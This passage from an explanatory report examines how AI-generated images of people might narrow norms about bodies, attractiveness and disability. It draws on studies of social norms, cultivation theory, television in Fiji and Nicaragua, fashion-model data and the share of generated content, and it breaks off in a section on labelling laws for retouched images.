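In the experiments described so far, people looked at pictures alone and answered for themselves. But a norm also depends on what people think others do and approve of. Imagine a swimming club whose members all privately think any body is fine in a swimsuit. After months of advertisements full of slim bodies, a few members suspect that the others have become stricter and start wearing T-shirts in the pool. The rest notice, conclude that others now find bare stomachs embarrassing, and cover up too. Covering up has become the club's norm even though no member's own opinion has changed.

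Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately reject a norm but follow it because they think everyone else supports it. *Engineering social change using social norms* (Prentice and Paluck, 2020) gives the example of university students, most of whom had misgivings about heavy drinking but believed it was a required part of campus life. When researchers brought students together to discuss the subject, drinking fell, especially among those most easily influenced by others.

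### How people work out what others think

Few people ever see a survey of what their neighbours consider an acceptable body, so they have to guess. Tankard and Paluck describe three sources for such guesses in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, and a generated picture could imitate each of them:

- Individual behaviour. A realistic picture of friends at a beach looks like evidence of who goes to beaches.
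- Summary information about a group, such as a sign saying that most hotel guests reuse their towels. Someone who requests twenty pictures of "people at a beach" may treat the results as a rough survey.
- Signals from institutions. If a hospital fills its website with slim young people, visitors may infer whom it expects to treat.

Institutions can strongly influence perceived norms. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Elizabeth Levy Paluck found evidence that the US Supreme Court's legalisation of same-sex marriage changed what Americans thought the norm was.

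Prentice and Paluck describe norms as hypotheses that people keep testing against what they see. A hotel guest who reads a sign saying that other guests reuse their towels may stop believing it after seeing piles of used towels on the housekeeping cart. Home energy reports, which tell households how their electricity use compares with their neighbours', avoid this problem because people can't see how much power their neighbours use. The reports reduce energy use, and the reduction persists after the reports stop.

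This suggests that generated pictures of bodies would distort beliefs that are hard to check more than beliefs that are easy to check. People can see how heavy others are by walking through a supermarket, but it is harder to find out what ordinary thighs look like without clothes, or what colleagues privately think of a fat applicant. Prentice and Paluck were not writing about bodies, so this is an extrapolation.

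### Private pictures and public ones

In an experiment reported in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2018), Eric Arias tested whether it matters that people know others have received the same message. The experiment took place in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous community in Oaxaca, Mexico. According to Kumar's *Brief 57*, Arias and a local organisation produced an hour-long audio soap opera about violence against women, which some people heard privately and others publicly.

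The programme changed norms when people heard it publicly but not when they heard it privately. Arias argues that a broadcast may persuade each listener and also tells listeners what everyone else has heard. Here the second effect seems to have caused the change. A woman who knows that her neighbours heard the same story can expect them to react differently the next time a man hits his wife.

By the same logic, a portrait that someone generates and shows to nobody should do little to change a shared norm, even if it makes that person unhappy. An AI-generated model in a bus shelter advertisement should do more, because everyone who waits there knows that the others have seen it. Social media falls in between, since users cannot see other people's feeds but can see that a picture has 40,000 likes. The Oaxaca experiment covered one close-knit community and a different norm, so it supports this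 reasoning only indirectly.

A radio drama in Rwanda after the genocide had a similar effect. It featured a couple from different ethnic groups, and listeners came to see such relationships as normal. This appeared to influence their behaviour without necessarily changing their personal beliefs. An experiment that measures only people's own opinions could miss this kind of change.

### Cultivation theory

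The communication researcher George Gerbner developed a different account, cultivation theory, which is based on repetition. He and colleagues explain it in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). According to the theory, people who watch more television are more likely to believe that the real world resembles the television world. Over years, viewers absorb the pattern that nearly all programmes share, and no single programme matters much.

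Gerbner's research group tested whether television shapes viewers' beliefs about the world. Each year from 1967, they recorded who appeared in a week of American television drama and what happened to them. They then asked people questions with a "television answer", such as how many people are involved in violence in a given week. About half or more of television characters were involved in violence in a given week, while fewer than 1% of Americans were victims of violent crime in a whole year. Among people of similar age, education and income, heavy viewers gave higher estimates than light viewers.

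The differences are consistent but small. Across hundreds of studies, the correlation between watching television and giving answers that match what it shows was about 0.10, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.2. For social media, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) pooled 66 samples in *Cultivation and social media* and found a similar average correlation of 0.123. The correlation was larger in younger samples and when researchers measured exposure to a particular kind of content instead of general use.

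Gerbner and colleagues reply that even light viewers watch several hours a day and live among heavy viewers, so comparing the two groups understates television's effect on everyone. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because if the whole population has absorbed the same message, comparing groups within it can't show the effect.

It is also hard to tell whether television makes people think the world is dangerous, because anxiety could lead someone both to stay at home watching more television and to see the world that way. The researchers call the question of which comes first "misleading and irrelevant", because people are born into a world that already has television. That may be reasonable for a theory of culture, but anyone deciding whether to regulate image generators needs to know whether the pictures cause the beliefs.

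### When opinions converge

In cultivation theory, mainstreaming is the process by which heavy viewing reduces the usual differences between social groups. The researchers used survey questions about whether people are selfish and untrustworthy. The table shows the share of Americans who gave mostly distrustful answers in 1980, 1983 and 1986.

| | Light viewers | Heavy viewers |
|---|---|---|
| No college education | 53% | 53% |
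| Some college education | 28% | 43% |

The gap between the two educational groups was 25 points among light viewers and 10 points among heavy viewers. If generated images worked the same way, the body ideals of groups that now differ, such as older and younger people or Ghanaians and Koreans, would become more alike.

Mainstreaming reduces the differences between people's opinions, while narrowing, in the sense used here, reduces the range of bodies that people accept. People could come to agree that a very wide range of bodies is normal. Mainstreaming would produce narrowing only if the pictures that shape their shared view show a narrow range of bodies, as most image generators' default outputs do.

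Critics object that cultivation theory assumes television has one message. McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis* calls this assumption especially weak now that viewers have scores of channels, and adds that people can take different meanings from the same programme. Image generators fit the assumption better in one respect, because systems from competing companies make many of the same choices about details a prompt leaves open. But users also write their own prompts, so someone who mostly asks for pictures of dragons will see few of the women these systems produce by default.

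### Television reaches Fiji

Ideally, researchers would study whether images change a community by observing it before and after the images arrive. The arrival of television gave them a few chances to do so. Television reached Nadroga, a province of Fiji, in 1995. Fijians there traditionally admired large bodies and hearty appetites, and discouraged dieting. Anne Becker and colleagues surveyed girls at two secondary schools within a month of television's arrival, and a new group at the same schools three years later.

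| | 1995 (63 girls) | 1998 (65 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a questionnaire about disordered eating | 12.7% | 29.2% |
| Made themselves vomit to control their weight | 0% | 11.3% |
| Binge eating | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Average body mass index (BMI) | 24.5 | 24.9 |

The first two changes were statistically significant and the other two were not. The girls had not become noticeably heavier, so weight gain does not explain the increase in vomiting. By 1998, 74% said they felt too big or fat at least sometimes. Of the 30 girls Becker's team interviewed, 83% said television had changed how they or their friends felt about their bodies.

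The study had no comparison group without television. Fiji was also moving quickly from subsistence farming to a cash economy, and films, magazines and videos had arrived before television. A girl might have wanted to be slim because she was looking for an office job and thought that employers preferred slim women. Of the girls interviewed, 40% said that losing weight would help their careers or make them more useful at home, which they may have learned from television or from employers. The researchers had also not asked in 1995 whether girls felt fat, so nobody knows how much that feeling had grown.

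If television created a new norm, it did so mainly among teenagers, and that norm conflicted with the one at home. In 1998, 31% of the girls said their parents thought they should eat more than the girls themselves thought was enough.

Becker's team later found signs that the norm passed from girl to girl. In 2007 they surveyed more than 500 Fijian schoolgirls. According to Society for Science's *The media's dangerous influence on body image*, girls who had not been exposed to Western media could still be affected through friends who had. This suggests that people who avoid AI-generated images could still pick up the standards those images promote. But friends tend to be alike in many ways, so it is hard to tell from a survey whether they influenced each other or were already similar.

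### Seven villages in Nicaragua

A better comparison comes from the Caribbean coast of Nicaragua, where the government was extending the electricity grid village by village. Neighbouring communities lived similar lives but had very different access to television, mostly for reasons residents did not control. *Television Consumption Drives Perceptions of Female Body Attractiveness*, by Boothroyd, Jucker and colleagues, describes three studies there.

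In the first study, 299 people from seven villages rated the attractiveness of 50 photographs of women whose BMI ranged from 11 to 42. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's ratings and took its peak as that person's ideal BMI. People who had watched more television in the past week preferred thinner and curvier bodies, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity, education and village. Watching about 3.4 hours a week rather than almost none was associated with an ideal about one BMI point lower, and further hours were associated with smaller differences.

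For a woman 153 cm tall, roughly the Nicaraguan average, one BMI point is about 2.3 kg. Four years of schooling had a similar association with the ideal, and belonging to the Mestizo group, whose culture is more European, was associated with an ideal about 2.5 points lower. Television was therefore one of several influences. One village was an exception to the pattern. Its residents had had electricity for six years but preferred bodies about as large as those preferred in a nearby village without it.

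The second study tested 31 people in a village with almost no television, two or three times each between 2014 and 2017. People tended to prefer thinner bodies when they had watched more television than was usual for them. This result was weak, and became statistically significant only after the researchers took ethnicity into account. Villagers also mostly watched television while travelling, so time in town could have been the cause.

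In the third study, an experiment, 71 people with little or no television at home adjusted a computer-drawn woman until she looked ideal. They then spent about 15 minutes looking at 36 pairs of fashion models, either all thin or all plus-size, and choosing a favourite from each pair. When they adjusted more figures afterwards, those who had seen thin models made their ideal woman about 0.9 BMI points thinner than before, and those who had seen plus-size models made her about 0.7 points heavier.

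At the end, the two groups' ideals differed by about 1.8 BMI points (d = 0.49), but the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3.5 points. The researchers did not test how long the change lasted. Participants may also have guessed what the visitors wanted, since they had just spent 15 minutes picking favourites among bodies of one kind.

The experiment shows that pictures can change the body ideals of people who have seen few pictures, and the survey suggests that television has a similar effect outside an experiment. This is the strongest evidence that images can change a community's ideals. But all three studies measured what people personally found attractive, not what they thought their neighbours approved of or which bodies seemed unacceptable, so they show that ideals changed but not that norms narrowed. A smaller study described by the University of Lincoln had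 62 women from the same coast design their ideal body. Watching more films and television was associated with the body's shape, but not with its size.

An adult in a rich country has already seen an enormous number of idealised bodies. Seeing more of them, generated by AI, might change that person's ideals less than television changed those of a Nicaraguan farmer, because even in the Nicaraguan villages, additional hours of television seemed to have less effect.

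### Searching for pictures instead of words

Research on gender provides evidence from people who already use the internet heavily. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared online pictures and texts about occupations and other social roles, and found that the pictures were more biased. For example, pictures of doctors leaned further towards men than written descriptions did. Women were also under-represented in the pictures.

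The researchers then asked Americans to look up occupations on Google, some by searching for images and others for written descriptions. Those who searched for images afterwards held more strongly gendered beliefs about the occupations, and the effect was still present days later. Few of the experiments on body image and generated faces tested whether effects lasted that long.

The Scimex news release *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias* suggests that one reason for the difference is that people process pictures more quickly than text and remember them better. Another reason is that a writer can mention a doctor without specifying the doctor's gender, but a photographer can't. The same is true of weight, age and many disabilities.

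Search results also exaggerate how young women are. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* summarises an analysis of 1.4 million online images, which found that women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles. Image generators learn from pictures like these, so people who generate a picture instead of searching for one may see the same bias.

The Google experiment, however, measured each participant's own beliefs about who does a job. Beliefs about which bodies are common may be harder to shift, as with the generated pictures of financial managers.

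### Twenty-five years of fashion pictures

If norms follow pictures, it is useful to know what a change in the pictures looks like. Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards*, collected 793,199 records of models' work in advertisements, magazine covers, magazine features and fashion shows from 2000 to 2024. Most of the records included the models' measurements as they or their agencies reported them. Weight was rarely available, so the researchers estimated body fat from height and waist. For women the formula is

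relative fat mass = 76 − 20 × (height / waist)

Female models based in the United States had an average relative fat mass of 18.4, compared with 38.5 for American women aged 16 to 29. This gap of about 20 points hardly changed over two decades. Relative fat mass estimates body fat percentage from height and waist size. A hypothetical woman 178 cm tall with a 62 cm waist scores about 18.6, while one 163 cm tall with an 87 cm waist scores about 38.5.

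The typical model's body also stayed almost the same, but the variety of bodies grew because the industry added a small number of much larger models. The standard deviation of hip size, for example, rose from about 2 cm to about 4 cm. A few models can have this effect. If the hip sizes of 99 models have a standard deviation of 2 cm, adding one model with hips 30 cm larger than their average raises it to about 3.6 cm but barely changes the median.

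The real figures fit this explanation. Plus-size models went from almost none in 2011 to about 1% in 2024, while the range covered by the middle half of models stayed flat. Diversity increased without a matching change in the ideal. A reader leafing through a magazine would still see the same thin body nearly every time, even though the standard deviation alone would suggest that fashion had become much more open.

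Ethnic diversity changed far more, with the share of non-White models rising from 13% in 2011 to 44% in 2024. The two kinds of diversity often appeared in the same person. From 2017, the odds of being plus-size were on average 4.5 times as high for non-White models as for White ones. Boucherie and colleagues think brands may be using one model to meet two demands. A developer who adjusted an image generator's defaults could create the same pattern without noticing, for example if the generator mostly drew fat people as Black.

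According to the Complexity Science Hub, the researchers found no comparable increase in the variety of body types among male models, although they had fewer records of men.

The researchers used two rules to study deliberate changes. In 2006 Milan Fashion Week barred female models with a BMI below 18.5, and in 2017 France began requiring a medical certificate without setting a minimum BMI. They compared the models in each city with those in other fashion capitals over the same years. In Milan, the score below which the thinnest tenth of models fell rose by about 1.35 points in the first year, while in Paris the rule made no clear difference. The version published in 2026, *Cultural evolution of beauty standards*, says more cautiously that numerical limits may work better, which is sensible because the study covers only one city under each kind of rule.

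Boucherie and colleagues measured what the industry published, so their records don't show whether the new plus-size models made viewers more accepting or whether viewers treated them as exceptions. The records do show that a large, well-publicised effort to diversify can leave the typical picture unchanged. It is therefore risky to assume that adding a few varied bodies to generated pictures would change what people regard as normal.

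### What absence teaches about disability

Research on weight and beauty concerns a standard that people might try to meet. With disability, scholars worry at least as much about people being missing from images. In the 1970s Gerbner and Larry Gross used the phrase "symbolic annihilation" for a group's absence from television. They saw appearing in a society's stories as a sign of mattering in that society. Disability scholars have made similar arguments. If posters, shop websites and school leaflets never show a disabled person, an architect may forget to plan for one, and a disabled teenager may conclude that places like those pictured are not for them.

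The evidence that a group's absence from images changes what the public believes is indirect, and findings about other groups are mixed. Gerbner and colleagues found that older people were rare in television drama, and that heavy viewers were more likely to believe, wrongly, that older people were fewer and less healthy than 20 years before. Men also outnumbered women on television by as much as three to one, but heavy viewers did not underestimate the number of women, though they tended to score higher on a scale of sexism.

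One explanation is that people can easily see that about half the population is female, but cannot easily see whether the number of older people is rising. Disability resembles both cases, because most people know that wheelchair users exist, but many impairments are invisible, so people have little to check a false impression against. If that is right, leaving disabled people out of generated pictures would not make anyone think that disability does not exist, but the few who do appear could strongly influence what viewers think other disabled people are like.

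### Inspiration and mediated contact

Portrayals might also improve attitudes. Psychologists have long found that contact between groups tends to reduce prejudice, and mediated contact extends this idea to people whom audiences meet only through media. In the Rwandan radio drama, for example, listeners followed a couple from different ethnic groups. But the drama concerned ethnicity rather than bodies, and it may have changed what listeners saw as normal more than what they personally believed.

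Paralympic coverage is the best-known example of positive contact with disabled people through the media. A very large audience watches disabled people compete at the highest level, and a viewer who admires a wheelchair racer may come to think better of disabled people in general.

Many disabled people dislike this kind of coverage. The Australian comedian and activist Stella Young popularised the term "inspiration porn" for pictures that present disabled people as inspiring simply for living with a disability, such as a child running on prosthetic legs above a slogan about trying harder. Young argued that these pictures use disabled people to make others feel better about their own lives, and that praising disabled people for ordinary activities shows how little others expect of them. Critics also object to stories about the "supercrip", an athlete who triumphs over disability by willpower,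 because they can imply that other disabled people have not tried hard enough.

Both sides could be right, because they describe different outcomes. A viewer may feel warmer towards disabled people after watching a sprinter on a prosthetic blade, and still be surprised to meet a disabled accountant. A questionnaire about warmth would show an improvement. To test Young's argument, researchers would need to ask about ordinary expectations, such as whether viewers think a blind colleague could manage a team. They would also need to compare the effects of pictures of Paralympians with those of pictures of disabled people at work or buying groceries. Image generators can produce closely matched pictures for that experiment, but only if they can show a blind manager without adding a blindfold.

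## How far generated images could shift norms across a population

Unlike television in the Nicaraguan villages, image generators reached people who already saw idealised bodies every day. To shift a population's norms, generated people would have to make up a large share of the people its members see, and look noticeably different from the people they replaced. The reactions that experiments measure within minutes would also have to last or recur.

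### How much of what people see is generated

No good figure exists for what share of the pictures of people in social media feeds, advertising or stock libraries come from image generators. Researchers and companies have instead counted things such as posts with AI labels, files in a library and advertisers who have tried a tool.

The best recent figures for social media come from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). At the end of August 2026, the researchers used new accounts to collect 10,722 posts from four platforms. Fifteen of their search keywords concerned public affairs, such as "flood" and "war", and five concerned AI, such as "madewithai". The table shows the share of posts labelled as involving AI.

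| Platform | All posts | Public affairs keywords | AI keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 34% | 19% | 74% |
| TikTok | 21% | 11% | 50% |
| YouTube | 12% | 5% | 33% |
| X | 5% | 1% | 18% |

The researchers warn that these are not platform-wide rates, because the keywords affected which posts they found. On Instagram and YouTube they collected only short videos. Many posts also lacked labels. When the team checked 500 posts by eye, only 58% of those made with AI or 3D software carried a label or other visible disclosure. The study did not report how many posts showed people.

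The effect of generated images on body norms depends as much on what they show as on how many there are. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found far fewer generated images in Instagram's search results than in TikTok's. The few in Instagram's top 30 results came from searches about history, the pope, Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. A generated picture of the pope, for example, is unlikely to change anyone's idea of a normal body.

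Exposure also varies between users. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimated that 12% of the images in election posts on X were generated and 10% of the people who shared such images posted 80% of them. Someone who follows one of those accounts may see generated images every day, while someone else sees almost none.

Stock libraries contain the highest shares of generated images. According to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), the photographer Robert Kneschke counted 313 million generated images and 342 million other works on Adobe Stock in April 2025. Generated images therefore made up about 48% of the library, up from 2.5% two years earlier. Adobe disputes the percentage.

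Most images in a stock library, however, never reach the public. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large stock image marketplace that began accepting generated images in December 2022, and 73% of the images in their data had never sold. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer figures, apparently from the same marketplace, which show that accepting generated images raised total sales by 82% and reduced sales of other images by 28%. So for every 100 sales that would otherwise have happened, there were about 182, 72 of them of other images. By this rough calculation, generated images made up about 60% of sales in the parts of the marketplace that accepted them.

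Figures for advertising are old or indirect. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed adverts on Taboola, which places adverts on news websites. After Taboola launched an image generator for its advertisers in July 2023, about 3% of the adverts' images came from it. The researchers could not see whether advertisers had uploaded images generated with other tools. By mid-2026, more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making adverts, according to PPC Land, but this figure counts businesses, not adverts.

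Generated images can make up a large share of the images available but a small share of those people view. A Pinterest spokesperson told EMARKETER that generated content accounted for a small percentage of views on the site, but didn't give a number (*Pinterest tries to address flood of AI content*).

Asking people how many generated images they see would not help much in measuring their exposure. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites studies in which people did only slightly better than guessing. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count photographs edited with AI. A reporter for Axios asked ChatGPT to make her look slimmer in a photograph, and found that she still looked like herself, with no obvious sign of editing.

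### What a 10% share would do to the average face

If a share s of the faces someone sees are generated, and people rate these faces g points more attractive than the faces they replace, the average rating of the faces that person sees rises by s × g.

Alvero and colleagues' audit found that g ranged from 0.34 to 2.06 points on a 7-point scale, depending on the generator. No reliable estimate exists for s, the share of faces seen that are generated, so 10% is only an illustration. If 20 of the 200 faces someone sees in a day are generated, the average rises by 0.03 to 0.21 points.

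The hiring experiment gives a rough idea of what such a rise might do. Eight of its 20 profiles had generated faces, which volunteers had rated 2.76 points more attractive than the real ones, so the average across all 20 rose by about 1.1 points. The share of the other applicants whom participants advanced to an interview was about 5 percentage points lower. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a rise of 0.21 points would reduce that share by about one percentage point, and a rise of 0.03 would reduce it by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

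An employer would not notice a one-percentage-point difference in interview rates, but across a million applications it amounts to 10,000 interviews. This assumes the effect is proportional and lasts beyond the experiment, and nobody has tested either assumption.

### Why a higher average is not a narrower range

A rise in the average attractiveness of the faces people see is not the narrowing that critics predict, because the faces may be as varied as before. A common measure of variety is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If R is the variance of the real faces' ratings and A is the variance of the generated faces' ratings, the variance of the mixture is

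V = (1 − s)R + sA + s(1 − s)g²

The last term reflects the distance between the two groups' averages, which is why a small number of plus-size models increased the variety of hip sizes in the fashion records. But if nearly all the models had been plus-size and alike, hip sizes would have varied less than before.

For illustration, the table uses a standard deviation of 1 for real faces (R = 1) and 0.5 for generated faces (A = 0.25), with g = 1.

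| Generated share of faces seen | Rise in the average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.015 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.415 |

With these values, adding a small share of generated faces makes the mixture slightly more varied, and its variance falls below the starting point only when more than a quarter of the faces are generated.

With the audit's lowest gap (g = 0.34), the variance falls as soon as any generated faces are added, and is about 0.94 when 10% of the faces are generated. With the highest gap (g = 2.06), it stays above 1 until about 82% of the faces are generated.

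The value of A matters too. The audit's 27 generators combined had a relative variance of 1.53 when measured with one scoring program. If A were 1.53, the mixture would be more varied than the real faces at every share. A could be much lower for a single product.

A group can also disappear without the variance showing it. About 42% of American adults are obese, compared with 2.1% of the people in Warren and colleagues' pictures from DALL·E 3. Suppose the real people someone sees match the American adult population. If 10% of the people they see are generated and resemble those in the DALL·E 3 pictures, the share who are obese falls from 42% to about 38%, which would be hard to notice. If 90% are generated, it falls to about 6%.

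These calculations describe what people see. They don't show which bodies people would accept as normal, because no experiment has measured how acceptance depends on the mixture of images people see.

### Reasons to expect a larger effect

All 23 systems with enough rated faces in Alvero and colleagues' audit produced faces that people rated more attractive than those in ordinary photographs. Their effects are therefore less likely to cancel out than if some systems produced plain faces and others beautiful ones. Magazine editors also share tastes, but a generator can reproduce the same look in millions of pictures for people who never thought about how attractive the faces should be.

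Goldberg found that generated images in the stock marketplace were "heavily concentrated" in their characteristics, meaning they resembled each other. Goldberg and Lam had earlier found that variety across the marketplace rose by 28% to 35%. A cluster of similar images can still add variety if it differs from the existing images. Goldberg also reported that other artists moved into niches. The measurements covered whole images, including backgrounds and style, so they do not show whether bodies became more or less varied.

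Users may also accept what a generator offers. For *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion*, Dutoit and Caramiaux (2026) asked 14 designers, illustrators and other visual professionals to illustrate a news story about a man in his 40s and his grandmother in her 90s who visited every US national park together. Stable Diffusion often left the man out or made him look as old as his grandmother. When the prompts were less detailed, it gave the old woman white hair, glasses and a cane.

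Some participants changed their ideas to suit the generator, and others dropped theirs and worked with whatever it drew first. All of them had little or no experience with image generators, so experienced users might persist longer. But most people who make a picture for a leaflet or a blog are not experts either.

Exner and colleagues found that AI-generated images in ads got more clicks than human-made ones only when they didn't look AI-generated. Viewers were more likely to think a human had made an image if it included a face or scored high on a program that rates aesthetics. Advertisers who keep whichever images get the most clicks might therefore end up with more polished pictures of people.

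### Generated images as training data

Thibodeau described a feedback loop in which generators learn from earlier generators' pictures. A simple model shows how this could reduce variety. Suppose 10% of the people in real photographs are fat, and a generator draws fat people half as often as they appear in its training data. If the generator is trained only on photographs, 5% of the people it draws are fat.

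If half of the next generator's training data came from the first generator, fat people would make up 7.5% of that data, and the new generator would draw them 3.75% of the time. If each later generator learned from the same mix of photographs and its predecessor's images, the figure would settle at about 3.3%. It would stay above zero because each generator's training data would still include photographs of fat people. If 90% of the data were generated, the figure would settle at about 0.9%.

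The numbers are invented, but two findings support the basic idea. First, generated material is already common online. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. That estimate covers only text, but the Adobe Stock count suggests that generated images may also have become common in some places. Second, generators can exaggerate their training data. The face generator StyleGAN2 seemed to do this when its faces scored above the portraits it was trained on.

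Developers can interrupt the loop by removing generated images from their training data or by adding more photographs of the people their systems leave out. Generated images are harder to remove when nothing marks them as AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that social media platforms stripped most of the hidden markers that AI tools attach to images, although OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still recognise some. No published study appears to have tracked body size or disability through successive generators trained on generated images.

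### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Many generated pictures replace advertising that was already idealised. Professional fashion models outscored generated faces by between 0.60 and 0.85 standard deviations in Alvero and colleagues' audit. Suppose that generated faces are 1 point more attractive than the ordinary faces they replace, but 0.7 points less attractive than the models they replace. If a share q of the generated faces replace models, the average change for each generated face is

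(1 − q) × 1 − q × 0.7

This is zero when q is about 59%. If more than that share of generated faces replaced models, the average face people see would become less attractive. Nobody knows the value of q, though it is probably higher for clothing than for other products. In Exner and colleagues' comparison of generated and human-made adverts, the most common categories were technology, personal finance, and home and garden, where advertisers would be less likely to use a fashion model.

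Lower costs could also make images more diverse. A photographer who wants to sell a picture of a wheelchair user repairing a bicycle must find and pay a suitable model for an image that few customers may want. With a generator, the same picture costs almost nothing. Goldberg and Lam found that image production rose by about 160% in small markets, compared with 85% in large ones, so generators seem to help serve small markets.

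But this works only if the generator can draw the person correctly, and current systems often draw larger bodies or missing limbs incorrectly. Disabled and fat models could also lose work. Goldberg and Lam's estimates imply that production of non-AI images fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people.

People can also choose what they see. Pinterest has introduced controls that let users see fewer generated images, according to Dataconomy. The controls can work only on images the platform recognises as generated, and they don't affect posters in bus shelters. Users who like idealised pictures can choose to see more of them.

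### Why current trends can't be blamed on AI

If a survey next year found that young women's ideal body had become thinner since 2022, when Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public, the timing would fit image generators as the cause. It would also fit several other changes from the same years, most of which would tend to make the ideal thinner.

GLP-1 weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy have become very popular. Unlike pictures, they change the bodies people see at work and at home. A woman who notices that several of her colleagues have become slimmer may change her idea of what is common because she has observed a real difference. The drugs may also affect what people expect of each other, since someone might now see being fat as a choice not to take them. McGrath (2026), in *What Will "Ugly" Look Like in 50 Years?*, cites a July 2026 study which found that women were more likely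 to marry or get a new job after taking the drugs. Women who hear about such results have a reason to want to be thinner, whatever pictures they see.

Cosmetic procedures could have a similar effect on ideas about faces. McGrath writes that, according to plastic surgeons, some patients want to stay competitive in workplaces that favour youth. Fashion and celebrity culture may also have returned to extreme thinness, but the experts who described this to Axios gave no figures. The fashion records that Boucherie and colleagues analysed end in 2024, so they can't show whether models have become thinner since then.

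The causes also affect each other. Katy Bruchmann, who researches social comparison, described a cycle to Axios in which celebrities become thinner, virtual influencers copy them, and real people then try to match the influencers. If she is right, there may be no single answer to how much of the change is due to AI. For example, drugs alone might lower the ideal BMI by 0.3 points and generated images alone by 0.1, but both together by 0.6. The extra 0.2 points would come from the combination.

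### Studies that could separate the causes

Researchers could look for changes that the other causes can't easily explain. Weight-loss drugs, for example, could make people less accepting of fat bodies, but they are unlikely to affect attitudes to a missing arm.

| Possible change in norms | Weight-loss drugs | Cosmetic procedures | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bodies seem less acceptable | Likely | Possible | Possible |
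| Wrinkles seem less acceptable | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Limb differences seem less acceptable | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

If acceptance fell only for larger bodies, drugs would be the more likely explanation. If it fell for all three, generated images would become a more plausible cause, though politics and other influences can also change attitudes to disability.

Researchers also need to record what people see. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* describes a study that used a browser extension to detect AI-generated writing as people browsed normally. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that people have used a similar extension from GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, to scan 43 million posts, of which it flagged about 18% on the main social networks between July and October. Those results concern text, but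 a version for images could count how many show people, how many of those people are generated, and what their bodies look like. Volunteers who install an AI detector may not be typical, so researchers would have to recruit a representative group.

They would also have to correct for the detector's mistakes:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 14% of images, catches 90% of the generated ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true share of generated images is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 10.6%. Without this correction, the estimate can be above zero even when none of the images are generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* shows that the uncorrected share of pages with AI text was well above the corrected estimate even before commercial language models existed.

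A randomised experiment would give the clearest evidence of whether generated images change norms. Volunteers could install software that controls their feeds for six months. One group would see its usual feed, a second would see no generated people, and a third would see generated people with a realistic range of ages, sizes and disabilities. Drugs, surgery and fashion trends would affect all three groups about equally, so any difference between the groups would come from the feeds.

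At the end, participants could sort photographs into normal and not normal, as in Bould and colleagues' trial, and say how they think most other people would sort them. If norms had narrowed, participants would sort fewer photographs as normal. The experiment would need about 1,600 people per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 6,300 per group for a difference of 0.05. Norms also pass between friends, so assigning whole schools or towns to each group might be better than assigning individuals.

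Where an experiment is impossible, researchers can use a rule that affects some places and not others. Goldberg and Lam did this for stock images. Their marketplace accepted generated images in most categories but not in those about brands, such as Starbucks, because of copyright concerns. The researchers compared the change in the first group with the change in the second:

effect = (after − before, where the rule applied) − (after − before, where it did not)

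The method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both groups equally. A similar study of body norms could use a country or a large retailer that bans AI-generated models in advertising. Researchers would survey people there and in a comparable place, before and after the ban. They would also ask about weight-loss drugs and cosmetic procedures, because the comparison would mislead if the drugs spread faster in one place than in the other.

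Pinterest's staggered release of its controls offers a smaller opportunity. The controls reached the website and Android phones some weeks before iPhones, a gap probably too short for norms to change, and iPhone owners may differ from Android owners in income and age. But researchers could use the delay to test whether the controls reduce the number of generated people that users see. They would have a much better chance of measuring an effect on norms if a platform staggered such a change over a year.

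## What labels, better defaults and stereotype warnings achieve

Governments, developers and disability organisations have already tried several remedies, although nobody knows how far generated pictures shift norms. Labels tell viewers about existing pictures, while better defaults and warnings to people writing prompts change which pictures get made and published.

### Laws on retouched bodies

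Laws on edited pictures of bodies are older than AI image generators. Since 2013, Israel has required advertisers to label pictures edited to make a model look thinner, and has barred models with a BMI below 18.5 from advertisements. Since October 2017, France has required the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial pictures edited to make a model's body look thinner or fuller. The fine can reach €37,500 or 30% of the cost of the advertisement. Since July 2022, Norway has required advertisers and paid influencers to add a standard label when they change the shape, size or skin of a body in a picture.

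A labelling law can discourage retouching before anyone sees a label, because advertisers who don't want to print one can avoid altering the model's body. On the day the French rule took effect, the picture agency Getty Images stopped accepting photographs in which someone had changed a model's body shape.

These laws are poorly suited to AI-generated people because they cover changes to a real body. An advertiser might avoid the label by replacing a retouched photograph with a generated picture of someone just as thin. France addressed part of this problem in a 2023 law on influencers, which introduced the label "virtual images" for AI-generated faces and figures in their commercial posts.

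### Why a label does little for body satisfaction

In a 2022 review in the journal *Body Image*, the psychologist Marika Tiggemann concluded that disclaimers saying a model was slimmed in editing do not reliably stop women from feeling worse about their bodies after seeing the picture.

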